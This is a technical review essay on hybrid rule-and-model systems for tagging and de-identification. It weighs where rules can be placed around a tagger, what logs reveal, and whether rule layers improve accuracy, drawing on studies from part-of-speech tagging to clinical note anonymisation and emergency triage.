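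Kovács and colleagues conclude that hand-written rules have always allowed this kind of repair and that neural models don't. The claim about rules is well supported, but they didn't test the claim about neural models. They had also asked the language model to find the personal details directly, without writing rules. Adding the same three sentences to that prompt would have shown how much of the benefit came from having rules and how much from the feedback.

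### Twenty-two rules against a neural tagger

The case for readable rules also depends on how many errors remain. Kovács and colleagues ran 22 learned rules on the benchmark's 127 full test documents and compared them with two systems from Pilán and colleagues, the Longformer trained for this task and the general neural tagger that had found the case numbers by luck. The benchmark's precision score gives more weight to words that are hard to guess from the rest of the document, because masking them loses more information.

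| System | Weighted precision | Recall, all identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 22 learned rules | 73.8% | 71.9% |
| Longformer, trained for the task | 85.0% | 91.9% |
| General neural tagger | 51.5% | 90.6% |

Kovács and colleagues compare the weighted precision of their rules with the unweighted precision of the other two systems, 83.6% for the Longformer and 44.1% for the general tagger. They therefore report that the rules lead the general tagger by nearly 30 points, but the lead is about 22 points when both are scored on the same measure. The Longformer's lead over the rules grows slightly, from about 10 points to 11.

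The rules did well for their size and for the amount of labelled text used to create them. The language model worked from 1,000 passages of at most 600 characters, while the Longformer learned from 1,013 whole documents. A reviewer could read all 22 patterns in an afternoon, which isn't possible with the Longformer's weights.

But the rules missed 28 of every 100 identifiers, while the Longformer missed 8. For direct identifiers, such as names and case numbers, the rules found 83% of individual mentions. The Longformer scored 100% on a stricter measure, which counts an identifier only if the system masks every mention of it in the document.

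Pilán and colleagues argue that recall matters most in anonymisation, because one visible name can identify someone however well the rest of the document is masked. An engineer can find which of the 22 rules masked a harmless word and see why its pattern matched. But if a name stays visible because no pattern matched it, the engineer has to work out what rule is missing, write it and test what else it matches.

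## Where can rules be placed around a tagger, and what does each placement reveal?

The 22 rules ran alone, so one of them was responsible for every label in the output. In a hybrid, the tagger supplies many of the labels, and what a log can reveal depends on where the rules act. Take the rule "a word without capital letters is not part of a name" and the word "works" in "Steel works as an attorney". An engineer could apply the rule at five different points:

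| Where the rule acts | What happens to "works" |
|---|---|
| Before the tagger | The rule deletes the name labels from the options for "works" |
| As a feature | The model gets a clue against a name and weighs it with other clues |
| In the training loss | Training penalises the model for giving such words a name label |
| In the decoder | Viterbi decoding considers only sequences in which "works" is O |
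| After the tagger | The rule changes the label to O, whatever the tagger chose |

An engineer can also divide the work by entity type, for example by letting rules find the dates and the tagger find the people.

### Deleting impossible labels first

Many words can be more than one part of speech, but their neighbours often exclude some of the options. After "the", for instance, "cook" can't be a present-tense verb. Tapanainen and Voutilainen (1994), in *Tagging accurately*, used about 1,100 reliable grammar rules of this sort and 200 less reliable ones. They also ran an HMM, the Xerox Tagger, on the same text. When the rules left a word with several readings instead of one, the system picked the reading closest to the HMM's tag.

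The test text had 26,711 words from newspapers and magazines. In the table, an error is a word whose correct reading is no longer among the options.

| Stage | Words still ambiguous | Errors so far |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, with guesses for unknown words | 37.6% | 23 |
| Reliable rules | 6.4% | 94 |
| Less reliable rules | 3.6% | 169 |
| Choice based on the HMM's tag | 0.0% | 391 |

A later stage cannot restore a reading that an earlier stage deleted, so anyone with the correct answers can trace each error to the stage that caused it. The dictionary caused 23 errors, the reliable rules 71, the less reliable rules 75 and the final choice 222. If deletions are logged, a wrong one can also be traced to the rule that made it.

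The rules made the system much more accurate. The hybrid got 1.46% of words wrong, while the HMM alone got 6.38% wrong, though part of that came from translating between two sets of tags. But the rules mostly removed the easy errors. Tapanainen and Voutilainen point out that 57% of the hybrid's errors arose in the last stage. That stage, which is the harder part of the system to explain, handled at most 3.6% of the words (about 960) and got nearly a quarter of them wrong.

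Some of the 222 errors weren't caused by the HMM either. The rules and the HMM used different tags, and a table translated between them. In one sample of 76 uses of "as", 73 were conjunctions under the HMM's tag scheme, but 57 were prepositions under the rules' scheme. The researchers also tried a cautious version, which used the HMM's tag only to discard readings that the table didn't list for it. This left 2.2% of words ambiguous and produced 220 errors instead of 391. The other 171 errors appeared only when the system had to choose a single reading, and the published figures don't separate errors caused by the HMM from those caused by the table.

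In this system the HMM tagged the text independently, so a deletion affected only one word. *Serial Combination of Rules and Statistics* (Hajič, Krbec and colleagues, 2001) instead connected the two parts in series. First, 80 hand-written rules deleted tags, and then an HMM chose among those that were left. The text was in Czech, whose many word endings call for a very large set of tags. The rules could examine a whole sentence, while the HMM considered only three tags at a time. One rule used the fact that a Czech clause has only one finite verb (a verb with a tense and a subject). If one word in a clause was certain to be a finite verb, the rule deleted the finite-verb reading from every other word in that clause.

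The rules reduced the average number of possible tags per word from about 3.5 to 2.7 and kept the right tag for 99.66% of words. The HMM's accuracy rose from 95.16% to 95.38%.

One wrong deletion came from a rule that assumed a preposition needs a noun, adjective, pronoun or numeral somewhere after it. In "do kdy" ("till when"), an adverb follows the preposition "do", so the rule deleted the correct reading of "do". Tracing the deletion to this rule let the team see the false assumption and propose an extra condition to repair the rule.

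However, wrong deletions by the rules directly account for at most about 7% of the hybrid's errors. The right tag was missing for 0.34% of words after the rules ran, while the final output was wrong for 4.62%. Some of those "wrong" deletions came from mistakes in the dictionary or the reference labels. In the remaining errors, the right tag was available and the HMM chose a different one.

A log of deletions would also leave out some of the rules' effects. The HMM chooses the tags for a whole sentence jointly, so deleting a possible tag from one word can change the tag chosen for its neighbour. If the rules deleted every tag a word had, the system restored them all and the HMM chose among them. This is a sensible precaution, but unless the log records the restoration, an engineer won't know that the rules failed on that word.

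### Rules as features

*Integrating High Precision Rules with Statistical Sequence Classifiers for Accuracy and Speed* (Liao, Light and Veeramachaneni, 2009) discusses three ways to add rules to a tagger such as a CRF. One is to turn each rule into a feature and retrain the model. The name lists in Sutton and colleagues' experiments were features of this kind.

With a CRF, a log can show that the rule matched and how much weight it had. Suppose a customer supplies a list of companies that the tagger must not miss. The tagger will still miss a listed company if other evidence outweighs the feature for that list. The engineer can see that the weight was too low, but not why. Liao and colleagues mention that the rule may have been less precise in the training text than its author expected, or may have matched too rarely. The rule may also have overlapped with another feature, as the surname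 list did with "Dr". In a neural tagger, the rule's result usually enters the network along with the word's vector, and there may be no single weight to look up.

This placement also makes editing rules much less convenient. For example, if the company list contains many ordinary words, training might give it a low weight. If an engineer then removes those words, the list becomes much better evidence, but the tagger keeps the old weight until someone retrains it. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, warn that a model may have adapted to the flaws in its inputs, so improving an input can make the output worse. They suggest that teams keep using a frozen copy of the old input until they have fully tested the new one.

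### Rules in the training loss

Rules can also replace labelled examples during training. Keita, Homan and Diarra (2025), in *R2T*, did this for Zarma, a language of Niger with very little labelled text. A native speaker and a researcher spent about four hours writing the rules. A neural tagger then trained on 25,000 unlabelled sentences with this loss:

$$L=0.85\,L_{\text{lex}}+0.08\,L_{\text{syn}}+0.02\,L_{\text{dist}}+0.05\,L_{\text{oov}}$$

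$L_{\text{lex}}$ covers rules about words and their endings. For each word, the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the total probability the tagger gives to the tags the rules allow. The word "no", for example, can be an auxiliary or the verb "to give". If the tagger gives these tags probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the loss is $-\log 0.8$, or about 0.22. Swapping the two probabilities would not change the loss, so the tagger can still use context to choose between the tags.

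$L_{\text{syn}}$ penalises pairs of neighbouring tags that break the grammar rules. $L_{\text{dist}}$ discourages the tagger from using only a few tags, and $L_{\text{oov}}$ discourages confident answers on words that no rule covers.

The best version of the tagger had an average F1 of 0.968 across the tags. A tagger trained on 300 labelled sentences scored 0.975, and a simple program that looked up each word in the same rules scored 0.584. So the network learned a great deal that isn't in any individual rule. That makes the method useful, but it also means that reading the rules won't explain much of what the tagger does.

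A clear rule can fail in the loss because it only adds a penalty there, as the verb "wani" ("to play") shows. When an early model tagged "wani" as a noun, the team marked it in the word list as always a verb. The version of R2T with a transformer still systematically tagged it as a noun. Giving the verb tag a probability of 0.2 adds about 1.6 to the loss for that word, and training may still settle on weights that leave this penalty in place. Keita and colleagues suggest that the transformer may have diluted the signal from individual words, or that it was too large for the amount of text. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

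An engineer can record how much each rule adds to the loss during training. After training, the tagger runs without the rules, so a trace of a new sentence can't include them. The engineer can still easily search the output for violations, such as every "wani" tagged as a noun, and correct them with a second copy of the rule. This fixes the label but doesn't explain why the tagger didn't learn it in training. Keita and colleagues didn't test the tagger with individual parts of the loss removed, so nobody knows how much each part contributed.

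### Constraining the decoder

Liao and colleagues prefer to run the rules first and then have Viterbi decoding search only for sequences that agree with them. The Czech system similarly limits its HMM to the tags that remain after its rules run. Liao's rules, however, fix one label for a word instead of deleting a few. If each token has four possible labels, six tokens beginning "Microsoft on Monday" allow 4,096 label sequences, and fixing the labels of those first three words leaves 64.

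Liao and colleagues give the example "Steel works as an attorney." Their CRF labelled "Steel works" a company because the name was in a list of companies. One of their five rules excluded words without capital letters from names, apart from numbers and about 70 exceptions, and it applied to "works". The scores below are invented and ignore the rest of the sentence.

| | Company | Person | Outside |
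|---|---|---|---|
| "Steel" | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| "works" | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 |

The model also scores each move from one label to the next. Company to company adds 1.0, person to outside adds 0.8, outside to outside adds 0.5, and company to outside subtracts 0.5. All other moves add nothing. The five best sequences are:

| "Steel" | "works" | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Company | 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 | 4.5 |
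| Person | Outside | 1.8 + 1.2 + 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Person | Company | 1.8 + 1.5 + 0 | 3.3 |
| Company | Outside | 2.0 + 1.2 − 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Outside | Outside | 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.5 | 2.2 |

Without rules, the tagger labels both "Steel" and "works" as company. A rule that corrects the output afterwards changes "works" to outside but leaves "Steel" incorrectly labeled as a company. If the rule constrains the decoder instead, the decoder considers only sequences that label "works" as outside, and the highest-scoring one correctly labels "Steel" as a person.

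The improvement makes the trace harder to follow. The log records that a rule matched "works", but it has no entry for "Steel", whose label also changed, because no rule matched that word. To find the connection, an engineer has to run the decoder again without the rule and compare the results. For a CRF, the scores then explain the change. "Steel" alone scores 0.2 higher as company than as person, but once "works" is labelled outside, the transition score favours person by 1.3.

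If several rules match in one sentence, removing them one at a time may not reveal their effect. Two rules could each be enough to change the tag on "Steel", just as either title in "Dr Oneil MD" was enough to suggest a name. Removing only one rule would then make no difference, so the engineer would have to remove both.

A wrong rule can spread its effects in the same way. Suppose a text does mention a company called "Steel works", and the scores are the same. Applying the rule to the output afterwards would make one label wrong, but using it to constrain the decoder would make both wrong.

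Liao and colleagues tested both methods on the CoNLL-2003 test set, about 1,000 articles from Thomson Financial, and the MUC news collection. These are the F1 scores:

| Text | No rules | Correction afterwards | Constrained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 83.69 | 85.36 | 85.76 |
| Thomson Financial | 85.30 | 87.99 | 88.28 |
| MUC | 90.43 | 90.06 | 90.11 |

Constraining the decoder raised F1 on two collections and lowered it slightly on the third. It beat correcting the labels afterwards by only 0.05 to 0.40 points, so repairs like the one to "Steel" made little difference overall. On MUC, recall rose from 88.72 to 89.37, but precision fell from 92.22 to 90.86. The team suspected that the rules were introducing errors, but did no error analysis. The system made it possible to trace such errors, so they could have listed every label the rules changed and counted the right and wrong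 changes for each rule. With only five rules, this would not have been a large job.

The gain in speed was much clearer. Constraining the decoder cut the running time to 56–62% of the time without rules, while correcting the output raised it to 108–114%. Much of the saving came from skipping many of the feature calculations for words that the rules had already labelled. This makes debugging harder, because the log then doesn't record what the CRF would have chosen for those words. To check whether a rule is still needed, an engineer has to run the full model as well.

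### Correcting the output

Rules that correct the tagger's output give the simplest log. For every word, the system can store the tagger's label, any rule that changed it and the final label. Comparing these records with the correct labels shows how many errors each rule fixed and how many it caused. This works even when the tagger is a commercial service whose internals are unavailable.

The log doesn't show why the tagger was wrong, and the rule doesn't stop it from making the same kind of mistake elsewhere. As with "Steel", the tagger's labels for neighbouring words also stay the same, even if the corrected label would have led the model to change them.

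A correction can also leave an illegal sequence of labels. If a tagger marks "The Steel Company" as B-ORG, I-ORG, I-ORG, and a rule removes "The" from the name by changing its label to O, the remaining labels are illegal in IOB2 because no B begins the name. The program that turns labels into names may discard "Steel Company" or treat "Steel" as the start of a new name. Its decision belongs in the log, because otherwise an engineer may blame the tagger for a name that this program dropped.

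### Giving some entity types to rules

Rules suit some entity types much better than others. In the RuleChef experiments, the first rules the language model wrote did well on dates and codes and very badly on people and organisations. A team can therefore use rules for some types and train a tagger for the rest.

Bazin, Tannier and colleagues (2025), in *Development of the user-friendly decision aid Rule-based Evaluation and Support Tool (REST)*, offer a method for making this choice. An expert first highlights phrases for each type in a sample of documents. The tool then measures how repetitive the wording is:

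$$H=\frac{T-U}{T}$$

$T$ is the total number of words in the highlighted phrases for one type, and $U$ is the number of different words. If the phrases contain 200 words, of which 40 are different, $H$ is 0.8. The user then tries to cover the phrases with a few patterns, which the tool runs over all the documents. To qualify for rules, a type needs enough highlighted phrases, sufficiently repetitive wording, and patterns with precision and recall of at least 75%.

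The choice depends on the type of information. In the cancer reports tested, three groups of phrases covered every highlighted mention of smoking status, but for physical signs of illness, the four best groups covered only 6.85% each.

A senior and a junior medical expert used the tool on 12 types of information, and each took a little over two hours. They agreed on 11 types and chose rules for five of those. They disagreed about biomarkers, because the senior expert wanted the value of each test and thought that patterns for its name weren't enough. This small test checked whether two people reach the same decision. Bazin and colleagues didn't compare rules with a trained tagger for each type, so the test doesn't show whether the decisions were good.

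Dividing the work by type makes it easy to find the component that produced a wrong entity. If the system marks an ordinary number as a date, the date rules are responsible. Anyone can read the list of types, unlike a learned classifier that chooses between several taggers. The cause of a missed entity can be harder to find. If the date rules run first and remove "April" from "April Jones", the tagger finds only "Jones". This looks like the tagger's mistake because the tagger handles people, but a date rule caused it. The log therefore has to include the text that each rule removed.

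*A Hybrid Method for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* describes a system for Vietnamese. One of the paper's datasets has 26 types but fewer than 1,200 examples, which leaves little to learn from for each type. The system therefore merges related types into groups, trains a neural tagger to recognise the groups, and then uses rules to restore the exact types. If the final type is wrong, the tagger may have assigned the wrong group, or a rule may have assigned the wrong type within the right group. An engineer can tell which happened only if the system logs the tagger's original label.

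### When someone retrains the tagger

A rule that improves one version of a tagger can harm the next. Suppose a tagger often labels football clubs as locations, so an engineer adds a rule that changes every location label in a football report to organisation. In the test reports, the tagger labels 100 names as locations, of which 80 are clubs and 20 are real places. The rule corrects the labels on the 80 clubs but mislabels the 20 places.

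Later, the team corrects the training labels and retrains the tagger. It now labels only five clubs as locations, along with the same 20 places. The numbers of errors on these names are:

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Old tagger | 80 | 20 |
| Retrained tagger | 5 | 20 |

Retraining removed 75 of the tagger's 80 errors, but the hybrid makes as many mistakes as before. If the team tests only the hybrid, they may conclude that the new training labels were useless. The log won't show a problem, because the rule still does what its author intended.

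Sculley and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call a correction cascade. A team trains a second model to make small corrections to the first model's output, and may then add a third to correct the second. Each addition makes it harder to work out what improving the first model would do. The team can eventually reach an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single component more accurate makes the whole system worse. Their corrections were learned, but a hand-written rule creates the same dependence if it was designed around the tagger's mistakes. The football example is milder because the improvement is wasted but does no harm.

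They suggest adding features that let the original model learn the correction, or building a separate model for the new task. In the football example, the tagger could receive a feature that identifies football reports. This avoids the outdated rule but replaces something an engineer can read with another learned weight.

Retraining the later component doesn't always solve the problem either. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which one model uses another's output. In a system for detecting cars and pedestrians, they found that improving an earlier model could make a later one worse, even after retraining the later one. One possible reason is that the two models have different objectives. The first may improve on cases that don't affect the second while losing information that the second needs.

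A Czech word in the nominative case can't follow a preposition, so a rule based on that fact remains true after the tagger is retrained. The football rule, by contrast, was useful only because the old tagger confused clubs with places. Where possible, an engineer should write rules about the language or the text, not about the current tagger's errors. A rule that does depend on those errors needs a note of the tagger version and the errors it was written to repair.

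Even a small change to training can alter which errors a model makes. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, studied parsers, which work out the structure of a sentence. They counted negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. When they trained the same parser twice on the same data, changing only the random starting point, 1.55% of words flipped from right to wrong. These words made up 18.8% of the second parser's errors.

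They also trained a parser for voice commands on four fifths of its data and then on all of it. The share of commands it parsed correctly rose from 85.04% to 85.67%, but 2.98% of all commands went from right to wrong, while about 3.6% went from wrong to right. Some corrections written for the first parser would therefore no longer be necessary, and new errors would appear that no correction covered.

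Cai and colleagues reduced such flips by having the new model propose several answers and using the old model to choose among them. This keeps more of the old behaviour, but an engineer has two models to examine when the answer is wrong.

Regression tests are a simpler precaution. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically running a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, its instructions or the underlying documents change. The paper is about language models, but the method suits hybrid taggers well. After retraining, the team can run the old and new taggers on the same cases, with and without each correction. In the football example, this would produce the table above and show that the rule should be removed.

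The test cases have to include real places from football reports. If they were all clubs that the old tagger had mislabelled, the rule would pass every test even if it wrongly labelled real places as clubs.

A fixed collection also can't include errors that nobody has seen yet. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no warning sign that identified negative flips in every setting after language models were updated. A team that retrains its tagger therefore also needs to compare the old and new versions on newly labelled text, including sentences that no rule matches.

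## Do rule layers make the output more accurate?

The rule for football reports showed that the value of an override depends on the tagger as much as on the rule. A short formula gives the condition for when an override helps.

### When an override helps

Suppose a rule replaces the tagger's label on a share $c$ of all tokens. On those tokens, the rule is right at a rate $r$ and the tagger at a rate $m$. In a text of $N$ tokens, the tagger alone would get $cNm$ of these labels right, and the rule gets $cNr$ right. The other labels stay the same, so accuracy changes by

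$$c(r-m)$$

A rule that fires on 2% of tokens and is right 95% of the time can raise or lower overall accuracy, depending on the tagger. If the tagger is right on 90% of those tokens, the rule raises accuracy by 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 percentage points. If a better tagger is right on 97% of them, the same rule lowers accuracy by 0.04 points. The rule's own precision is 95% in both cases, so logging it would not show the difference.

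The rate $m$ has to be measured on the tokens where the rule fires, because a tagger can be right on 99% of all tokens, most of which are easy, and still get half of the telephone extensions wrong. An engineer can skip both rates and count how many labels the rule corrected and how many it made wrong.

Liao and colleagues' results fit this pattern, because their rules raised F1 on the two collections where the CRF was weaker and lowered it on the one where the CRF was strongest. But three collections are too few to establish a trend.

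Many rule layers add entities instead of replacing labels, and then the condition for a higher F1 is more lenient. If a tagger predicts $P$ entities, $T$ of them correctly, and the text contains $G$ true ones, its F1 is $2T/(P+G)$. Suppose rules add $n$ new entities and a share $q$ of them are correct. The score becomes

$$\frac{2(T+qn)}{P+G+n}$$

Adding entities raises F1 whenever $q$, the fraction of them that are right, is more than half the old F1. For a tagger with an F1 of 0.96, the threshold is 48%. Adding entities also can't lower recall, as long as the tagger's own entities stay in place. An imprecise rule can therefore be worth having in de-identification if it finds identifiers the tagger misses.

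### What the contests showed

De-identification is a good place to look for evidence because many teams have worked on the same medical notes. The research project Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside (i2b2) ran contests with 889 records in 2006 and 1,304 in 2014. A third contest, in 2016, used 1,000 psychiatric notes.

Systems that combined rules with statistical taggers did well in de-identification competitions. Four of the eight teams in 2014 combined rules with CRFs, and Zhao and colleagues report that the top three systems were all hybrids. *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) says the winning team, from Nottingham, ran a CRF and then a set of patterns and dictionaries. Yang, Lyu and colleagues' own system had a similar design and came second in 2016. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) also notes that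 hybrids were often near the top of the rankings.

However, a ranking compares whole systems, and the winner may just have had the best CRF. One 2014 team wrote a single pattern for each standardised type, such as phone numbers and email addresses. The patterns had 97.92% precision and 1.64% recall, so they could have added at most 1.64 points of recall, even if the team's CRF had missed every identifier they matched. Zhao and colleagues point out that none of the earlier hybrid papers measured what the rules contributed.

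The contests also tested systems on notes from the same source as the training data. When Yang and colleagues trained a neural tagger on the 2014 notes and ran it on notes from the University of Florida's hospitals, F1 fell from 95.5 to 85.7. Such a drop lowers $m$ and should give rules more room to help, unless the rules also depend on how notes are written at one hospital.

The Florida team gave the network lists of cities, postcodes, and the names of patients and staff as features, rather than letting the lists override its output. Together with features for word shape and part of speech, the lists raised F1 to 87.4. Further training on 233 labelled local notes raised it to 92.9. The notes therefore helped much more than the lists, but labelling them took three annotators.

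### Forty-three learned corrections

Zhao and colleagues set out to measure directly how much rules contribute. They used the 2014 contest data, which has 23 types of identifiers, with 17,405 identifiers in 790 training records and 11,462 in 514 test records. Scoring required exact matches.

They didn't write their rules by hand, apart from a few starting patterns. The rest came from transformation-based learning, a method that Brill described for part-of-speech tagging in 1995 and that Ramshaw and Marcus used to find noun phrases. It works as follows:

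1. Simple patterns give each token a first label. For instance, one pattern labels any four-digit number a date.
2. The program compares these labels with the correct ones. For every mistake, it proposes rules that would fix it, such as "if the current token is this word and the previous token has two characters, change label A to label B".
3. It tries each proposed rule on the whole training text and scores the benefit. A rule that fixed 50 labels and broke 10 would have a net gain of 40.
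4. It keeps the best rule, applies it, and starts again from the corrected labels.

The program produced an ordered list of 43 rules, one per round. The order matters because a later rule may correct errors introduced by an earlier one, so an engineer who wants to explain a label has to follow the whole sequence. Each rule satisfied the override condition when the program chose it, at least on the training text. But each rule had to improve on labels from the earlier rules, not on labels from a strong statistical tagger.

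The table shows the test results. The neural tagger is an LSTM with a CRF on top.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting patterns | 69.28 | 33.53 | 45.19 |
| Patterns and 43 learned rules | 91.92 | 90.36 | 91.13 |
| CRF | 97.58 | 93.30 | 95.39 |
| Neural tagger | 96.91 | 95.74 | 96.32 |
| All three taggers combined | 98.15 | 95.41 | 96.76 |

An F1 of 91.13 is impressive for 43 rules. Some of that accuracy may come from statistical models, though, because a rule's conditions could refer to labels from Stanford CoreNLP, a general-purpose language toolkit. An engineer might trace an error to a rule and find that it fired because another tagger had labeled the word as a person.

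The team used a support vector machine classifier to choose among the taggers' proposals, based on which taggers proposed an entity, its type, and whether it overlapped with other proposals. Letting these rules override the neural tagger wherever the two disagreed would almost certainly have made the output worse. But a weak tagger can help if the classifier learns when its proposals are likely to be right.

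To find out whether the rules did help, the team removed one part at a time:

| Combination | F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All three taggers | 96.76 | |
| Without the neural tagger | 96.07 | −0.69 |
| Without the CRF | 96.66 | −0.10 |
| With the starting patterns but no learned rules | 96.46 | −0.30 |
| Without any rules | 96.42 | −0.34 |

Removing the rules hurt the ensemble more than removing the CRF did, although the CRF alone is much more accurate than the rules alone. This is probably because the CRF and the neural tagger make many of the same mistakes. In "SVR of 1739", where the number is a measurement of blood circulation, both labelled "1739" a date. The rules didn't, and the classifier rejected the date label. In another note, only the rules found the patient's name in "family contact: Talissa Irish", and the classifier accepted it. The paper lists six such cases, all of which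 the ensemble got right, but it doesn't count the cases where the rules caused the classifier to make a mistake.

The gain of 0.34 points amounts to about 38 more correct entities among 11,462, if the number of predictions stays the same. Zhao and colleagues give no variance or significance test. Rücker and Akbik's tagger had a standard deviation of 0.27 points when only its random starting point changed. Their test set was different and smaller, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a single run isn't enough to rule out chance as the cause of the gain.

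The ensemble also had lower recall than the neural tagger alone, 95.41% compared with 95.74%. By my arithmetic, it missed nearly 40 more identifiers but made roughly 145 fewer false predictions.

Scoring was strict, so some of these misses had the right text but the wrong boundaries or type. Still, a hospital that cares most about preventing leaks might prefer the neural tagger. The team reports only F1 for the versions without rules, so it's unclear whether the rules contributed to the loss of recall.

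Nor did the gain bring a readable decision, since the classifier compares each proposal with stored training examples and adds up weighted similarities.

### Rules beside stronger models

Newer de-identification systems have better models, so the override condition suggests that rules should add less to them. Two studies from late 2026 tested this by running the same system with and without its patterns.

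*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes a system that combines rules for matching patterns such as dates and phone numbers, a transformer tagger trained on clinical notes, and Gemma 4, a language model that runs on a hospital's own computer. The system removes everything that any of the three detects. The table gives results on 1,127 nursing notes containing 844 identifiers. An identifier counts as found if a prediction overlaps any part of it.

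| Detectors | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Clinical tagger | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Language model | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Clinical tagger and language model | 98.7% | 57.1% |
| All three | 98.7% | 56.2% |

The patterns were about as precise as the language model, but they added no measurable recall because the other detectors had already found the same identifiers. Adding them also lowered precision by almost a point.

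A list of names and places from the US census did more damage. Without the language model, the list raised recall by about 3 points. Added to the model, it raised recall only from 96.3% to 96.7%, which is two or three identifiers, and cut precision from 71.7% to 51.7%. If each identifier found corresponds to one prediction, the list added around 440 false alarms. The share of added predictions that are correct, $q$, is then below 1%, and it would have to exceed about 41% for F1 to rise.

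These are development results from one hospital's notes, which Burkin also used to choose the settings. Burkin didn't test a list of local names alongside the language model. On the same collection, a list of hospitals added 11 points of recall to an older rule-based tool called deid. The patterns stayed in the system for other reasons, including a final check that blocks the output if an identifier from the patient's record is still visible.

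*TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026) reports the more careful test, which added patterns to a transformer tagger and ran it on 1,381 notes from Stanford and the 1,304 notes from the 2014 contest. On the Stanford notes, recall changed by −0.1 points (95% interval −0.3 to +0.1) and precision fell by 0.6 points. On the contest notes, recall rose by 0.3 points (interval 0.1 to 0.4), or about 80 more of the 27,298 identifiers, and precision fell by 0.3 points.

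These small totals conceal larger changes for some types. The table shows precision and then recall on the Stanford notes, in percent.

| Type | Patterns alone | Tagger alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 98 / 92 | 97 / 94 | 95 / 95 |
| ID numbers | 94 / 56 | 92 / 90 | 92 / 91 |
| Locations | 93 / 38 | 78 / 55 | 74 / 51 |
| Web and email addresses | 82 / 82 | 90 / 67 | 72 / 67 |

For locations, the patterns were much more precise than the tagger (93% against 78%), yet adding them lowered both precision and recall. The patterns alone made only about 13 wrong location matches, while the combined system lost about 20 correct locations, so those wrong matches probably don't explain the whole loss. For web addresses, the patterns alone found 82%, but the combined system found no more than the tagger did. Both results suggest a problem in the step that settles overlaps between predictions,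 where even a good rule can lower the score if the system handles its matches badly.

Rules did better in *A Hybrid Method for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition*, the paper on the Vietnamese system that redraws the tagger's spans. It compares several neural taggers with and without this step on three datasets, and the rules raised F1 by roughly 0.6 to 0.8 points each time. This consistency is encouraging but a little odd, because a tagger with an F1 of 73 gained about as much as one with an F1 of 90, although the weaker one made far more mistakes that rules could have fixed. The paper gives no variance for these scores.

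Almost all of the rise from 73% to 84% that the paper's abstract reports on a shopping dataset comes from using a different network. In the detailed results, the scores without the rule step are 73.05 for BERT and 84.48 for RoBERTa, a related network trained for longer. The rules add 0.61 points to RoBERTa's score.

The abstract also reports a rise from 36% to 60% on news about rare wildlife, but the text attributes most of that rise to extra training data. The table for that dataset repeats the numbers from the COVID-19 table, so it can't support the claim. In a manual review of 100 errors, 85 were still partial matches, the kind of mistake the rules were supposed to repair.

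Other recent studies use rules without isolating their effect. *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives* (2026) uses rules to find phone numbers and email addresses, and a language model to find home addresses and similar details. Presidio found 94% of phone numbers at 88% precision, which supports this division of work. But the ablation tested a module in the language-model part, so the rise in F1 for home addresses from 0.56 to 0.78 is not evidence that rules improve accuracy.

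*De-identification of clinical notes with pseudo-labeling using regular expression rules* uses 51 patterns to label notes, then trains two BERT models on them. The patterns can't tell apart words with the same spelling, and they fail on typing errors. The researchers think the models learned some of these mistakes, which lowered precision for some types until people corrected the labels. As in R2T, the final models run without the rules.

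### Rules around a language model

RuleChef uses a language model only to write its rules. Other systems run a language model on every text and add rules around it, which raises the question of whether making decisions readable reduces accuracy.

Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, tested this for Noora Health, a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp. The system has to flag messages that describe an emergency. Originally, a language model read each message with a list of danger signs and decided itself whether to flag it.

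The clinicians then wrote 231 rules describing how they decide. For example, reduced movement of the baby is an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first. The team tested the rules in two ways. In the first, they put the rules in the model's instructions and let the model decide. In the second, the model extracted symptoms from a vocabulary of 184, along with details such as the trimester, and an ordinary program applied the rules. The test set had 427 messages, of which 147 were emergencies.

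| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides, using danger signs | 65.4% | 56.5% | 60.6 |
| Model decides, using the rules | 58.6% | 83.7% | 68.9 |
| Model extracts symptoms, program applies the rules | 62.0% | 81.0% | 70.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model written rules to read, which raised recall by 27 points. Having a program apply the rules made decisions traceable but didn't clearly change accuracy. Because the confidence intervals of these two systems overlap, Jagga and colleagues conclude that auditability came with "no measurable quality loss". The auditable version cost about 1.5 times as much per message.

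That conclusion is fair if "measurable" is read literally. The auditable system caught 119 emergencies to the other system's 123, and raised about 14 fewer false alarms. With only 147 emergencies, the test could easily miss a real difference of several percentage points in recall. The auditable system's recall was 76% among women receiving routine antenatal care, compared with 85% for the other system, and 91% among women with high-risk pregnancies, compared with 81%. Neither difference is statistically significant, but both are large enough to matter if they are real.

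Rule layers more clearly help with debugging. In one missed emergency, a pregnant woman reported a blood pressure of 167. The model extracted severe hypertension correctly, but the relevant rule applied only to women enrolled as high-risk, and she wasn't. The clinicians could see that the rule was too narrow. In a false alarm, the rule was fine but the extraction was wrong, because someone asked what to do if an unborn baby had swelling on its lungs and the model recorded that the mother had difficulty breathing.

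Since the system went live in June 2026, the clinicians have added 48 rules without changing the model's instructions. Jagga and colleagues say the clinicians can do this without causing regressions or rerunning a costly evaluation. A new rule can't change what the model extracts, but it can cause false alarms. The clinicians had to narrow one existing rule because it flagged any prolonged bleeding after birth.

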